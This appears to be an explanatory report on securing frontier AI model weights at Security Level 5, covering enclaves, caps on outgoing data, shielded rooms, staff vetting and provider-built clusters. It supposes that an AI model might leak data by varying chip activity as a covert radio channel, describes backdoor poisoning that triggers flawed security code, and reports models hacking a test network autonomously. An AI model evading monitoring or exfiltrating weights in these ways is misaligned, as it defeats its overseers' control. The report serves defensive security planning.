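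Within this network, developers may use only weight enclaves to train models, run them and study their internal workings. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Bulk transfers of weights should therefore never travel over cables between cities, where a thief could tap them.

This rule makes it hard to train a model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. Any transfer too big for the enclave's outgoing connection has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may become infeasible. They speculate that each site could carry out reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks) and swap updates by drive once a day. A courier delivering two terabytes a day would move an average of 185 megabits per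 second, but the chips would have to work for a day between updates.

Every program in an enclave must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature, which stops an intruder from running malware there. The draft also bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so a researcher cannot open a command window and copy the weights.

Researchers can still test new code elsewhere on the SL5 Network, on confined machines that hold no protected weights. A model in the enclave might design an experiment and write the code, which would then run outside the enclave. The slow checks therefore apply only to programs that touch the weights. They would still burden people who study a model's internals, since a new question often needs a new program.

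Data that travels between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If a state has found a flaw in one device, or bribed someone to put a back door in it, the other device still encrypts the data. A state that could defeat one device in ten could defeat both in one case in 100 if their weaknesses were unrelated. Real devices may share chips or software, so the benefit is probably smaller. The devices must pass a US government test for cryptographic equipment. A stricter class of device, certified by the NSA, is preferable under the draft, but only the government and its contractors can get it.

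### How long two terabytes take to leave

As RAND does for SL4, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap the speed of outgoing data, so that hacked software can't raise the limit. They would put the cap at the edge of each enclave. The cap works however the thief got in, even if nobody notices the theft.

The time needed is the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection. If a model's weights take up *S* bits, the cap is *B* bits per second, the thief needs a fraction *f* of the weights, and compression shrinks that part *c* times, the theft takes

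*t* = *f* × *S* / (*c* × *B*).

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. A full copy takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office cable, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The last column below uses the limit RAND suggested for SL4, 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which is about 25 kilobits per second for this model.

| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 25 kilobits per second |
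|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| A tenth of the copy | 27 minutes | 18.5 days | 2 years |
| A full copy, compressed 16 times | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |
| A full copy, compressed 100 times | 3 minutes | 2 days | 10 weeks |

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress a model more than a company that has to keep it fast and accurate, then repair the damage with some retraining, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Brown and colleagues tested this mainly on small models, so the 100-fold figure is uncertain for a frontier model. But if it holds, RAND's SL4 limit would delay a thief by only ten weeks.

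Stealing only part of the weights might save a thief as much time as compressing them. RAND advised developers to assume that a tenth of the data could be enough, while Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. Multiplying the two savings would overstate the total, because compression already removes the parts of the weights that a thief can do without.

A slow theft also gives the defender longer to notice. If *p* is the chance of catching the thief on any one day, the chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is

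(1 − *p*)^*T*.

If a theft has a 1 percent chance of being detected each day, a thief who needs 185 days to copy the weights goes unnoticed about 16 percent of the time. Compressing the weights 16 times shortens the theft to about 12 days and raises the chance of going unnoticed to 89 percent.

The draft leaves the size of the cap to each developer and lists it among its open questions. Suppose a developer wants a copy of its model's weights to take a year to leave the enclave, even if the copy is compressed 100-fold. The cap would have to be about 5 kilobits per second, enough for roughly 100 words of uncompressed text a second, or 9 million words a day. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text, or 5,000 words, a day. At that rate the enclave could serve about 1,800 people, which might be enough for the developer's own researchers but is far too few for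 a public product. Thousands of AI agents doing research could also use up the allowance quickly.

Developers can do more work under the same cap on outgoing data by sending out less for each task. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending only a plan for a weaker model to carry out.

Compressing the answers would help too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Anthropic, describes a method that reduced answers to about 3 percent of their original size. A model shortened its own answers, and the text was then compressed using a language model that the receiver also has. At that rate, the same 5 kilobits per second could serve roughly 60,000 people.

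In Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method, a small model outside the cluster sends ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt at a problem, and a large model answers each with a single bit instead of text. On problems that the small model had failed and larger ones could solve, the small model then got 23 to 72 percent right on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from letting the small model reason for longer, rather than from the large model's answers. When the small model answered its own questions, it fixed 19 percent of its failures on a test of school mathematics, compared with 23 percent when the large model answered them. On a test of competition mathematics, the small model did better when it answered its own questions. The rewriting method is therefore the more convincing way to save bandwidth.

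The cap applies to each enclave separately, so a thief inside ten enclaves could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish ten times as fast. But data that leaves an enclave only reaches the rest of the SL5 Network, and the thief would still have to get it across the air gap.

A bandwidth cap sized to protect model weights gives almost no protection to small secrets. Thiergart noted that a valuable training method can be a few lines of code. Even the 5-kilobit-per-second connection would transmit ten kilobytes of code in 16 seconds. RAND has a separate five-level scale for protecting such insights, with its own list of 44 attack vectors.

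The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. A two-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket, so the draft's rules for rooms and staff matter as much as those for networks.

### Rooms built for secrets

The draft requires any machine that can access protected information to be in a Red Zone, a room built to a suitable subset of the rules in the directive ICD 705 and its technical standards. These public documents set the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material.

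The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes or ducts. This is meant to stop an intruder from crawling in above a false ceiling, or a builder from leaving an opening to use later. Soundproofing keeps microphones outside from picking up sound from inside. The rules ban windows unless a safety code requires them, and any required windows must stay shut and block light and radio signals.

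Each entrance has two interlocking doors with a small space between them, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in an approved container. A running server can't be locked in such a container, so the 5-minute limit seems right for a data hall.

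The draft bans phones and all other wireless devices, as well as cameras and microphones used for video calls. A hacked phone could record a conversation or send out data that a nearby machine had leaked to it. Cables that carry traffic from an enclave out of the Red Zone to another building must run through a hardened pipe with alarms, even if the data is encrypted. The intelligence rules require such pipes only for unencrypted data.

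Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and changes the current on its power line, and a state with good antennas may be able to work out what the equipment is processing. The US government calls both this problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST. Under the draft, metal shielding keeps radio signals inside the room, and filters on the power supply hide the changes in current.

Racks that process protected weights need their own shielding too, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The shielding also keeps malicious software from getting around the bandwidth cap by varying a chip's activity to send a message by radio. Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced AI model might send messages this way as well. Such a channel would be far too slow for two terabytes of weights, but at one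 bit per second it could send a 32-byte encryption key in just over four minutes.

These rooms would be expensive, and the draft doesn't settle how many a developer needs. It also leaves open whether an enclave should have its own building or only its own room or rack, whether weaker shielding would be enough, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that several Red Zones might share.

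### Who may enter

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the people who look after the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The checks and obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Checks | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
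| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Two-person approval for sensitive actions, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, plus intensive monitoring | Special rules for handling weights, and restrictions after leaving the company |

The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Repeat checks are meant to catch someone who was honest when hired but has since run into debt or come under pressure from a foreign government.

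Sensitivity levels depend on what a person can access, which avoids most of the argument about who counts as an insider. An Amazon technician who works unescorted in the room would therefore need the same vetting as an Anthropic researcher. Outside companies' developers get sensitivity levels too. A vendor without SenL-5 can enter a Red Zone only if a SenL-5 holder escorts them throughout and someone logs everything they do.

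Even people with SenL-5 must have another authorized person with them at all times in a Red Zone, so a spy would need an accomplice or would have to distract a colleague. Two people, at least one of them with SenL-5, must also approve sensitive operations on weights. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither half works alone.

The two-person rule is weaker if colleagues can choose their partners. The draft quotes a government catalog entry that suggests rotating the duty, which helps only for a while. Suppose 100 people have SenL-5, a state has recruited two of them, and the developer pairs everyone at random each shift. The two spies would work together about once every 99 shifts. A state that plans for years can wait that long, so the developer still needs searches at the exit and logs that neither partner can change.

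A cluster the size of Abilene's would need about four escorts a day if one accompanied each technician, and about eight if two did. All eight would have to pass the highest level of vetting and be willing to spend their shifts watching technicians do routine work such as replacing cables.

### A design for running finished models

RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data center, which would only run finished models, covers a narrower job than the draft standard. In its report, RAND combines three main ideas:

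- **Partitioning** divides the site into separate parts, so that an attacker who breaks into the part that receives requests has not yet reached the part with the weights.
- **Data diodes** are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common kind has a light source at one end, a sensor at the other and no path back.
- **Formally verified protocols** are rules for exchanging data between the parts, with a mathematical proof that they do what the designers intended.

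Diodes make hacking much harder because an attacker usually needs replies from the machine. An attacker might hide a malicious command in a request, but the diode that carried it in can't carry the result back out. The model's answers still have to leave by another route, and weights could be hidden in them, so designers also need to control what travels on that route.

Formal verification is practical at Security Level 5 partly because the design has so few features. AWS needed about 330,000 lines of models and proofs for one small part of its Nitro software, so verifying a whole data center is impractical. RAND would remove every function the site doesn't need and use formal methods on the most important components.

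Comer and Young's March 2026 talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, seems to describe the same project at an earlier stage. They based their design on the losses they wanted to prevent rather than on a list of known attacks. Their design was a custom site with fixed software, no networking, few people and tight control over anything brought inside. Users would get intermittent service and have to accept delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside."

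RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. The limits it accepts on connectivity, software and physical access would be difficult even for some of its intended users. The intermittent service in Comer and Young's version would suit an intelligence analyst who can wait until morning better than an emergency team. Fixed software is also awkward because developers replace their best models every few months, and each replacement means opening a site designed to stay closed.

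Serving a finished model is still much easier to secure than training one. The weights no longer change, so the site can load them once and never needs to write out another copy. The software can stay the same for months, which gives reviewers time to check it. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of one modern rack, while a large training run needs thousands of racks that constantly exchange data. The site's output is mostly text, so a strict bandwidth cap is realistic. Few people need to go inside, because nobody is doing research there.

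Training lacks almost all of these advantages and also brings in huge amounts of outside data. A secure inference center protects a model only after it arrives, so a state that wants the weights would do better to steal them from the training cluster, or from the drives carrying them there, if either has weaker protection.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are candid that private vetting may not be good enough. A company can check court records and call references, but it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with a foreign agency. Suppose vetting catches 80 percent of spies and a state sends three candidates. The chance that at least one gets through is

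1 − 0.8³ = 0.49,

or about half. The draft suggests that developers may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

Ordinary government clearances would also be difficult to use. In her talk, Thiergart said they take too long for the AI industry and that many of its technical staff, some in critical positions, are not US citizens. She also thought that dividing up information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much. It is still unclear how to apply comparable checks to foreign staff, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the planned monitoring. The legal uncertainty is a serious problem for companies based in San Francisco.

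The draft also doesn't settle who should inspect the rooms. The government accredits rooms for its own secrets, but under the draft the developer's chief security officer or a site manager would certify them. That person's employer may be racing competitors and could lose months if a room failed inspection. The draft raises the question of whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Certification by an outside inspector with no stake in the schedule would be more convincing.

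Even several encryption devices in a row may not protect a long-distance link against a top-priority state operation. The state could attack the devices instead of trying to break the encryption, for example by altering one before delivery. If developers can't secure the links well enough, large exchanges between enclaves will have to stay on physical drives, and a training run that spans several sites may be impossible at SL5. A device that stops all traffic when it fails is safe, but one breakdown could then cut off a site. Spare devices would reduce that risk, but each one must also be protected.

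The hardest problem may be the text, code and test questions that developers still have to bring into an air-gapped network, because a state can hide attacks in them. It might plant documents that train a model to write flawed security code whenever a certain phrase appears. The model would then put vulnerabilities into code inside the air-gapped network.

The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated tools have screened it. People then review what the tools flag, or a sample of it. That review seems manageable, since if the tools flagged one in 1,000 of a billion documents and each took a minute to read, about ten people could review them all in a year. Poisoned documents that the tools miss are the harder problem. Thiergart and colleagues say that current methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and that fully addressing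 the threat will take research breakthroughs. In the meantime, they want developers to record which version of the screening tools checked each piece of data, so that developers can rescan it when the tools improve. Rescanning would not help a model that has already trained on a poisoned document unless the developer was willing to retrain it.

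## Whether a provider-built cluster can reach Security Level 5

No company has shown that one of its clusters meets the draft SL5 standard. The draft is incomplete but detailed enough to check real sites against. Project Rainier and Abilene are useful to compare because Amazon designs and runs nearly everything at Rainier, while several companies share the work at Abilene.

### Rainier and Abilene against the draft

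The table sorts the main requirements into four groups: those already met, those the companies could add to a working site, those that must be planned before construction or chip manufacturing begins, and those with too little public evidence to judge. Most entries are inferences from what the companies have published about the two sites.

| Demand | Project Rainier | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| No other organization's programs on the machines | Met, most likely | Met, most likely |
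| No connection to outside networks | Can add later | Can add later |
| Each weight enclave inside one facility | Can add later, by splitting the cluster | Met, if a campus counts as one facility |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Can add later | Can add later |
| Only tested, signed code near the weights | Can add later | Can add later |
| Screening of all incoming data | Can add later | Can add later |
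| Vetted staff who work in pairs | Can add later for operators, too late for builders | Can add later for operators, too late for most builders |
| Sealed and shielded rooms | Must plan before construction | Must plan before construction |
| Shielded racks | Must plan before the next set of racks | Must plan before the next set of racks |
| Accelerators that protect themselves | Must plan before manufacture | Must plan before manufacture |
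| Hardware inspection before first use | Unknown | Unknown |
| Double-door entrances and guards who arrive within minutes | Unknown | Unknown |

The companies could add about half of what Security Level 5 requires, but some requirements would change what the cluster is for. To cut Rainier off from outside networks, Amazon would have to install separate copies of its control plane and key service inside the isolated network and find a safe way to bring in Nitro updates, and Anthropic would have to serve its customers from somewhere else.

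The rooms and racks are harder. Thiergart and colleagues want shielding planned into construction as far as practicable. If Abilene has 400,000 chips at 72 to a rack, it has about 5,600 racks. Each would need an enclosure that blocks radio signals but lets in roughly 120 kilowatts of power and enough cooling for that load. Oracle could buy shielded racks when it replaces the current ones. Sealing a finished hall would require contractors to reopen the walls around every pipe and duct.

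A provider could instead rebuild one hall. A hundred shielded racks would hold 7,200 chips, less than 2 percent of the site's chips. That would be far too few to train the developer's next model, though plenty to run a finished one for its own staff.

Both clusters were running by late 2025, so if nobody inspected the early hardware before switching it on, the chance to do so has passed. The Stargate site in New Mexico is a better candidate for SL5 than either cluster because it is still at an early stage of construction.

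### Training across several sites

Amazon built the Rainier cluster so that chips in several data centers could work together. The single-facility rule would prevent most of that.

Suppose a model has two terabytes of weights, each training step takes 20 seconds, and the sites exchange an update as large as the weights after every step. The connection has to carry

16 trillion bits ÷ 20 seconds = 800 gigabits per second,

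which is well within reach of modern fiber. Under a cap of 5 kilobits per second, one of those updates would take about 100 years. The sites would have to send drives instead, and with one delivery a day each site would run 4,320 steps between exchanges.

Researchers have made some progress on training with fewer exchanges. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team presented DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips typically trained separately for 500 steps before combining their results. At 20 seconds a step, the groups would exchange results every 2.8 hours. Exchanges by daily drives would be almost nine times less frequent, and DiLoCo was tested only on models that were tiny by frontier standards. A frontier run on daily drives might work, but the developer would risk wasting several months of computing.

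The couriers add risks of their own. If *n* sites train for *d* days and one site merges everyone's updates, the drives make

2 × (*n* − 1) × *d*

trips. Four sites and 90 days give 540 trips. A stolen drive is useless without its key, so the trips into an enclave are the bigger worry, because each drive could bring in malicious software.

Reinforcement learning suits separate sites better, since most sites only have to generate attempts at problems while one site updates the model. But a site that generated 40 gigabytes of attempts a day could send only 54 megabytes of them under the cap. The rest would travel on physical drives, and the model would learn from attempts made by a version at least a day old.

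The simpler solution is to keep each training run on one campus. This would restrict OpenAI little at Abilene, where all the chips are on the same campus. If Rainier's chips were spread evenly over three campuses, a run that takes 90 days on all of them would take 270 days on one campus. Anthropic could use the other two campuses for other work, so it would keep its total capacity, but its largest possible run would be smaller.

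Thiergart and colleagues don't define "facility", so it is unclear whether a whole campus counts as a single one. However, they require armored, alarmed pipes for enclave traffic between buildings, which suggests that one enclave may occupy more than one building.

### The classified clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle already run clouds with no internet connection for the US government. Amazon won a $600 million contract from the CIA in 2013 and opened a cloud region for Top Secret data the next year. It opened a region for Secret data in 2017 and a second Top Secret region in 2021. Microsoft also opened a Top Secret cloud in 2021, and Oracle sells isolated regions for classified work. In December 2022 the Defense Department chose all three companies and Google for contracts worth up to $9 billion to provide cloud services at every classification level.

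The Defense Department accredits clouds for Secret data at Impact Level 6 (IL6). The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of controls for frontier developers, uses IL6 as the baseline for SL5, changes some of its settings and adds new controls. This helps the providers because they have already done the ordinary security work that IL6 requires. Intelligence agencies accredit the Top Secret regions under their own rules.

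The people who run classified clouds are US citizens with security clearances, so a provider with a classified cloud already employs some people whom the government has vetted. The Defense Department systems that Microsoft's engineers in China supported were below the classified level.

None of the three companies publishes the size of its classified regions. The best indication is Amazon's November 2025 announcement that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and high-performance computing for government customers, starting construction in 2026. That is slightly more than Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts. But the figure includes GovCloud, which is not for classified data, and Amazon did not say how much would go to each region. The announcement is good evidence that Amazon expects to build secure computing on this scale, but it is not yet good evidence that Amazon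 can do so.

Vetting the people who run such a site looks easier than vetting those who build it. A large company could put the 550 or so workers at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus through strict vetting in a year or two. Vetting the 10,000 people who helped to build it would be a far bigger job, and construction crews keep changing.

Classified clouds have also had an easier job than training clusters, because they run finished models. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on its Top Secret cloud for intelligence agencies, and Amazon's classified clouds run versions of Claude. Training in a classified cloud would mean admitting researchers, many of whom are not US citizens, and bringing in new code every day.

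A Top Secret accreditation also does not prove that a system can stop a determined insider. In 2016 a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, stole a large part of the agency's collection of hacking tools from a classified network. The agency's investigators put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and could not be more exact because the network did not monitor its users. The upper figure would be enough for 17 copies of a two-terabyte model. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the material a year later. Schulte had a clearance and worked behind an air gap. A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped him from carrying out a drive, but searches and the two-person rule might have.

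Outside classified work, providers' main advantages are staff and control of the hardware. In 2024 Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, several times as many people as most frontier developers employed in total. This effort followed the Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft's security culture, so the figure is better evidence of what the company can spend than of how safe its systems are. Amazon's control over its Trainium chips is probably a bigger advantage, because Amazon can design the server, rack and building around any security features it adds to a future chip.

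### The objections to a provider-built SL5 site

A provider-built site involves more companies, and each is another place for a spy to get in. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of a serious security failure. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19,

or nearly four times the risk from one company. This overstates the problem at Abilene because a failure at Lancium, which has no access to the servers, is much less dangerous than one at Oracle. A developer that ran its own site would still depend on builders and chipmakers. The operator is the real addition, and it matters less if its staff face the same vetting, escorts and searches as the developer's.

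Delay is a more serious objection. If $40 billion of chips stay useful for five years, every day they sit idle wastes about $22 million, so a six-month delay to a building would cost about $4 billion. The developer can avoid most of that waste by scheduling the chips to arrive when the secure building is ready, but it still gets its computing six months later than a rival with an ordinary building. Starting with one building in eight would reduce the delay and give the provider practice before it committed a whole campus.

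Providers have answered the objection about shared management systems better than any other. Their classified regions have separate control planes, so a forged login in the ordinary cloud should not work in the Top Secret one. A separate control plane costs more to run and receives updates later. Many of the same programmers also write the software for both, so a provider would have to check each update before bringing it into the classified region.

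The developer bears the loss of research speed. If testing and signing a program took a day, a researcher who now tries five versions in an afternoon would need a working week to try them. Running most experiments outside the enclaves reduces the slowdown. The SL5 Task Force's six-month plan for switching to SL5 also lets developers put off the delays until a model is dangerous enough to justify them.

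That plan depends on preparing the slow parts in advance. A developer can change its access rules in six months, but it can't replace its chips or rebuild 5,600 racks in that time. It also has to foresee the dangerous model six months ahead. In the meantime, a state could steal an earlier model or hide a device in hardware that later becomes part of the enclave.

Someone also has to pay for the security. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why companies spend too little on it. The first is that much of the harm from weak security falls on other people. If a foreign state planted a back door to use in a war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. The second is that a company that pays for strong security on its own falls behind rivals that don't.

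A provider can reduce the second problem by spreading the cost across customers. Amazon serves Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and could use one secure design for all three. This works only if the customers have similar needs, but a developer that has to release a new model every few months has different needs from an intelligence agency.

Anthropic has since given some evidence that a leading company will accept a delay for the sake of security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the decision.

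Six weeks is enough time to reduce the number of people with access, change keys and improve monitoring, but not to add anything in the table that must go into the plans before construction. Yet Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company under that much pressure is unlikely to voluntarily wait years for a building.

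Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also proposed legislation to pace the development of frontier AI. If a law slowed every US developer equally, Nevo's second reason would be much weaker, because a careful company would not fall as far behind its American rivals.

### AI as an attacker

RAND wrote its scale in 2024, when an attacker's skill depended almost entirely on the people it could hire. Attackers can now get some of that skill cheaply from AI models. An international review of AI risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that groups associated with states were already using AI tools to help with cyber operations.

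The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defenses than those in its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

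| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reported these figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. To get in, the models tested their own guesses about how the network worked, and wrote or fixed software when they lacked a working tool. Models had not worked this way in the institute's earlier simulated networks. The institute's chief executive had expected the test to hold for much longer.

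The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A dozen runs is a small sample, but 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time if the true success rate were below 78 percent, so the model was very reliable under those conditions.

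Results on real systems are less one-sided. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38 percent), up from 34 (15 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol, one generation earlier.

These costs undermine the lower half of RAND's scale. The lone professional at SL2 has $10,000, which would buy about 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The SL4 attacker has $10 million, enough for nearly 60,000. Money no longer limits the number of attempts much, and a small group may be able to carry out software attacks that used to need a team of specialists. The public versions have safeguards that make this harder, but someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model to help steal the next one.

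AI hacking tools can't give attackers physical access to a building or change an air-gapped network they cannot reach. AI therefore strengthens the case for the physical parts of SL5 over defenses that rely on software having no undiscovered flaws. Shared control planes look riskier than they did in 2024 because they connect a dedicated cluster to a huge amount of code that attackers can now search for flaws with less effort.

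The air gap gives less protection when the attacker is the model inside it. A successor to GPT-6.2 Astra would be able to hack at an expert level and would run on the same cluster that holds the weights, though the bandwidth cap would still limit how much data it could send out.

Defenders can use the same models. A developer has its newest model before anyone else, and could use it to search its own and its provider's software for flaws. Nevo warns that defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to evaluate, approve and coordinate changes. But a provider with thousands of identical servers can develop one fix for each flaw and install it on all of them.

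### Forecasts for reaching SL5

In its 2024 report, RAND judged that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited that judgment in February 2026 when explaining why it had stopped promising to meet its highest security standards alone.

For AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers prevent even attackers backed by "top-tier states" from causing catastrophic harm with stolen weights. To do this, it suggests security roughly in line with SL4. That target seems low, because SL4 is not meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and stealing AI that could automate research would surely be one. Anthropic does plan "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

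The SL5 Task Force is more optimistic, and its target of 2028 or 2029 fits RAND's original five-year estimate. Crusoe needed about 21 months for the last six buildings at Abilene, so a secure campus begun in early 2027 could be built by the end of 2028 if the extra requirements added little time. Accelerators are a tighter constraint because a new chip usually takes two or three years from early design to delivery. To meet that target, developers would have to settle the chip's security features almost immediately.

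Developers' own forecasts are another reason to doubt that those dates are early enough. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks AI that could automate research may arrive as soon as early 2027.

Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 report, proposed a government "sprint" of two to three years to close the gap. No existing facility or security plan, in his view, could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a capable state that gave the theft high priority. He thought a highly secure data center was unlikely without government support and suggested three steps:

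1. The government studies feasibility, including whether it could convert existing government or commercial sites.
2. The Defense or Energy Department builds small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. These could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.
3. The government and companies build full-scale SL5 sites. The government would own them, and companies would help to run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

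Nevo estimated that the last step would cost tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary site on Abilene's scale already costs that much, so the estimate doesn't show how much the security would add. Under his plan, a provider could still build and run the cluster, with the government as its landlord.

Government help would also supply things that money can't easily buy. Nevo wanted agencies to share anti-tamper technology they have so far kept to themselves, and to test strategically important AI systems every quarter using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for vetting workers. Private companies run US nuclear plants, but federal law requires them to check workers' criminal records with the FBI.

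Gekker and colleagues also saw a need for government action. They found that states pose threats no single company can handle, and recommended public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage first in importance, ahead of every technical measure. Several of the authors work for security companies that could profit from such spending, as the paper discloses, but Thiergart and RAND also expect that developers may need the government's help.

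A cluster could provide valuable protection without reaching SL5. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a cap on outgoing data made stealing a model take a year, Chinese developers might already have matched the model by the time a Chinese thief had all of it. Rainier and Abilene could both add such a cap, along with searches at the exits.

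### What the US government has done

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to lead work with industry on new technical standards for high-security data centers. It wanted these sites to resist attacks by the most determined and capable states, which are close to RAND's description of the SL5 attacker. But the standards are meant for military and intelligence uses, so a commercial cluster that trains the same model would not automatically have to meet them.

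The same month, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory. It mainly wanted to speed up construction and use the sites' available land and power. These sites also have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, so they would suit the kind of pilot that Nevo proposed.

Congress went further for AI that the military buys. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for that AI. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, supply chain risks and theft, and it can cover companies that host a model as well as those that develop it. This gives cloud providers that want military business a reason to improve their security, but the law does not require the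 same protection for a developer's unreleased models.

Standards work is at an earlier stage. The law firm Wiley writes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the threats and challenges in NIST's July 2026 draft will shape later guidelines. One of those challenges is specific to large clusters. At a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, some hardware is always broken, and software has to work around it during a long training run without weakening security.

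The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of gaps in existing standards, argues that sites for training frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because each one concentrates so much value. This supports writing a separate standard for them instead of extending the rules for ordinary data centers.

A standard also needs someone to enforce it. RAND has compared three options: the government could enforce rules on high-risk developers, authorize developers for federal use, or leave certification to an industry consortium. It also outlined a fourth, in which companies regulate themselves with more government help. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would find federal authorization the most familiar, because their classified clouds already went through a similar process. Federal authorization would cover a training cluster only if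 the government insisted on inspecting where a model was trained as well as where federal agencies use it.

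## Labs taking control of their own data centers

A developer that distrusts its cloud provider can look for sites of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed deals for such sites in 2025 and 2026, and press reports often call them the developers' own data centers. Security depends less on who owns a site than on who decides which people may enter the building and what software runs underneath the model. An owner, a tenant or a contractor can make those decisions.

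### Owning, leasing and controlling a site

If a company owns a data center but hires another firm to run it, that firm's technicians still open the company's servers. A tenant with its own guards and technicians has more control, though it could lose the building when the lease ends.

| Arrangement | Duties that pass to the developer | Duties that stay with other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer rents a cluster from a cloud company | Its own programs, accounts and encryption keys | Nearly everything else, including the control plane |
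| Developer leases a site and hires a contractor to run it | Also choosing the contractor, setting rules for guards and technicians, and choosing the host software if the contract allows | Guarding, repairs, building controls and construction |
| Developer leases a site and runs it with its own staff | Also guards, badges, repairs, firmware updates and disposal of drives | Construction, the landlord's right of entry, and often power and cooling |
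| Developer owns a site and runs it | Also choosing the builder and approving every later change to the building | Construction work and the manufacture of chips |

A developer that hires a contractor relies on the contractor's workers to carry out the developer's rules. For example, Anthropic could require two people for every repair, but the contractor would supply both.

Leasing the chips makes it harder for the developer to keep control of the identity keys in broken accelerators, because it may have to return the accelerators unless the lease allows it to destroy them.

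### Anthropic's program with Fluidstack

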